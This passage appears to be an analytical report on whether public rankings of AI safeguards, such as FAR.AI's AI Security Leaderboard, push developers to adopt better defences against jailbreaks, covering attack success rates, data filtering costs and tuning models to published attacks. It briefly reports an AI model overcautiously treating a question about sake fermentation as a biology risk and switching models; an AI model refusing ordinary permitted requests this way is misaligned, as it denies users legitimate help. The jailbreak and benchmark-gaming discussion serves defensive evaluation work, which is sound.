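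Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the measures unusually frank for a launch post. Outsiders can now download the model and test how well it hacks, but they would also need the version Moonshot trained without the measures to repeat the comparison.

### Replies to the AI Security Leaderboard

In its ranking of deployed safeguards, FAR.AI named two developers whose models were cheap to break, Google and xAI (now doing business as SpaceXAI). Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, told a reporter that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity, and that Google was constantly improving its safeguards. SpaceXAI did not respond to the reporter's request for comment.

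Shah's point about severity is reasonable, since some domains are more dangerous than others. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that Gemini and Grok resisted attacks well on biology, arguably the most dangerous domain, but were much weaker on chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. However, Shah's reply does not account for why two competitors withstood the attacks that succeeded against Gemini.

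Neither company appears to have announced a change in response to the ranking. That is weak evidence that they ignored it, because the Leaderboard was four months old in early December and Gleave estimates that preparing a safeguard for use takes about a year.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in November, single attempts to jailbreak Google's Gemini 4 Neon succeeded 5.7 percent of the time on chemical weapons and 6.2 percent on biological ones. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4 percent on chemical weapons. (Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board.) These figures can't show whether Google improved after July, because Gray Swan and FAR.AI use different attacks and measures. FAR.AI could find out by running its original attacks on Gemini 4 Neon.

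Gleave also said that developers react very differently when FAR.AI privately reports a serious jailbreak. One may reply that fixing it is not on its roadmap, while another treats the same kind of result as its highest priority. Gleave did not name the developers.

SpaceXAI may choose weaker protection and accept a low rank for security because it advertises that it won't interrupt legitimate use. In its card for Grok 4.5, the company promises not to restrict any such use and never to fall back silently to another model. The safest competitors do restrict some legitimate uses. For example, Gleave once asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, and it treated this as a biology question and switched to a less capable model.

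### Do comparisons drive adoption?

The argument that comparative benchmarks lead developers to adopt better techniques depends on four premises:

1. Developers learn something from a comparison that they did not already know.
2. The better technique is worth its cost to them.
3. A company that falls behind in a public comparison suffers for it.
4. A better score means better protection.

Lack of knowledge seems to be a small part of the problem for leading developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that FAR.AI found the components of some successful jailbreaks in public forums and code repositories, where anyone could find them in about 15 minutes. The defenses are also public. The companies behind Gemini and Grok had already built strong protection for biology, so they evidently knew how to build it. DeepMind and IBM already had the answer from internal tests.

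Few businesses that buy filters have the staff to test 33 systems, so comparisons such as BELLS-O are more likely to influence these buyers than to influence the largest developers. That influence would be harder to observe, because a business has little reason to announce why it chose its filter.

#### The cost of changing

Cost explains slow adoption better than ignorance does, at least for filtering training data. Gleave says that independent researchers, the British institute and work sponsored by Anthropic have all supported the method, and that OpenAI used it for its open gpt-oss models. OpenAI released those models in August 2025, the same month *Deep Ignorance* appeared, so the published study is very unlikely to have prompted the decision. The method has not become standard elsewhere because, in Gleave's view, nobody wants to interfere with the most expensive stage of training.

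*Deep Ignorance* showed that filtering training data takes little compute. Developers presumably worry more that a mistake in the data could damage a model that is very expensive to retrain. A comparison on small models does little to reduce that worry, because it can't show how filtering would affect a leading model's other abilities.

Larger comparisons may be more affordable than they seem. Gleave estimates that FAR.AI could train a model similar to NVIDIA's small Nemotron Nano for about $100,000 a run, and a 120-billion-parameter model for about $2 million. Training the larger model once with filtered data and once without would cost about $4 million. That is a lot for a nonprofit, but FAR.AI's recent funding could cover it. A comparison at that size would address developers' main doubt much more directly than smaller ones do.

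Some techniques also reduce developers' revenue. According to Gleave, developers can afford to block a wide range of harmless biology questions to be sure of catching the dangerous ones. They can't do the same for cyberattacks, because writing malicious software closely resembles writing ordinary system software, and coding tools bring in much of their income. A filter that ranks first in a comparison because it flags more requests may be acceptable for biology but lose too much revenue when applied to coding.

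#### Reputation, law and incidents

Developers face some public pressure, but it is only loosely related to how they respond to outside findings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because it works with a range of outside testers. A company can earn that credit without adopting anything the testers recommend. xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in the same index, and it has not announced any change in response to its grade or its later place on FAR.AI's Leaderboard.

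Governments can put much more pressure on developers than rankings can. In June 2026 the American government, citing national security, imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline for several weeks. No ranking has had an effect that large. If Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards in those weeks, government pressure would be a more plausible cause than any benchmark.

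Voluntary commitments also seem to have mattered. Gleave attributes the strong protection for biology partly to companies' early commitments, which focused on it. Another reason is that biology has a clearer boundary between safe and dangerous questions. An outside group, SecureBio, helped draw that boundary with BioTIER, a scheme for sorting biological questions by risk. In this case, a third party influenced developers by giving them a tool for building a safeguard rather than by ranking them.

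Incidents can prompt change quickly, but they draw attention to whatever failed most recently. The promises of deeper access for outside evaluators followed OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, but the attack did not show which monitoring method would have caught it. An existing comparison could have been very useful then, because the company urgently needed to choose a better monitor. Comparisons may therefore matter most when they are ready before a law or an incident forces a developer to act. They might rarely prompt that action themselves, but they could lead the developer to choose a better technique.

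FAR.AI proposes that governments buy only models that meet its Minimal Standard. Developers whose models fell short would lose those sales, which would support the argument's weakest premise, that a low rank is costly to developers. The rule would also give developers a much stronger reason to pass the test by any means available.

### Tuning to the test

A developer can respond to a benchmark by blocking its attacks without becoming much safer against others, which could mislead readers of a ranking. In a hypothetical example, a tester publishes half of its attacks, withholds the rest, and tests two companies a year later.

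| Share of attacks that succeed | Published attacks | Withheld attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both companies, before | 40% | 40% |
| Company A, after blocking the published attacks one by one | 5% | 38% |
| Company B, after improving its protection in general | 10% | 12% |

A safety technique may rank ahead of another on published attacks even though it has hardly improved against new ones. Testing it on withheld attacks would reveal this, and FAR.AI could do so with the attacks it held back. Gray Swan keeps all its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

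Blocking known attacks still has some value. Many criminals will copy a jailbreak from a forum rather than invent their own, and company A is now much safer against them. FAR.AI's standard aims at this kind of protection, but it lists types of attack instead of exact prompts. Tuning a model against a broad type of attack will probably stop many variations that the testers never tried, which memorizing particular prompts will not do.

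CAISI tested a model that resisted AgentDojo's original attacks fairly well, and found that new attacks it had developed with the British institute worked far more often. A developer that relied on the original score would have greatly overestimated how well the model was protected. CAISI and the institute could add attacks because ETH Zurich had published AgentDojo in a form that others could extend.
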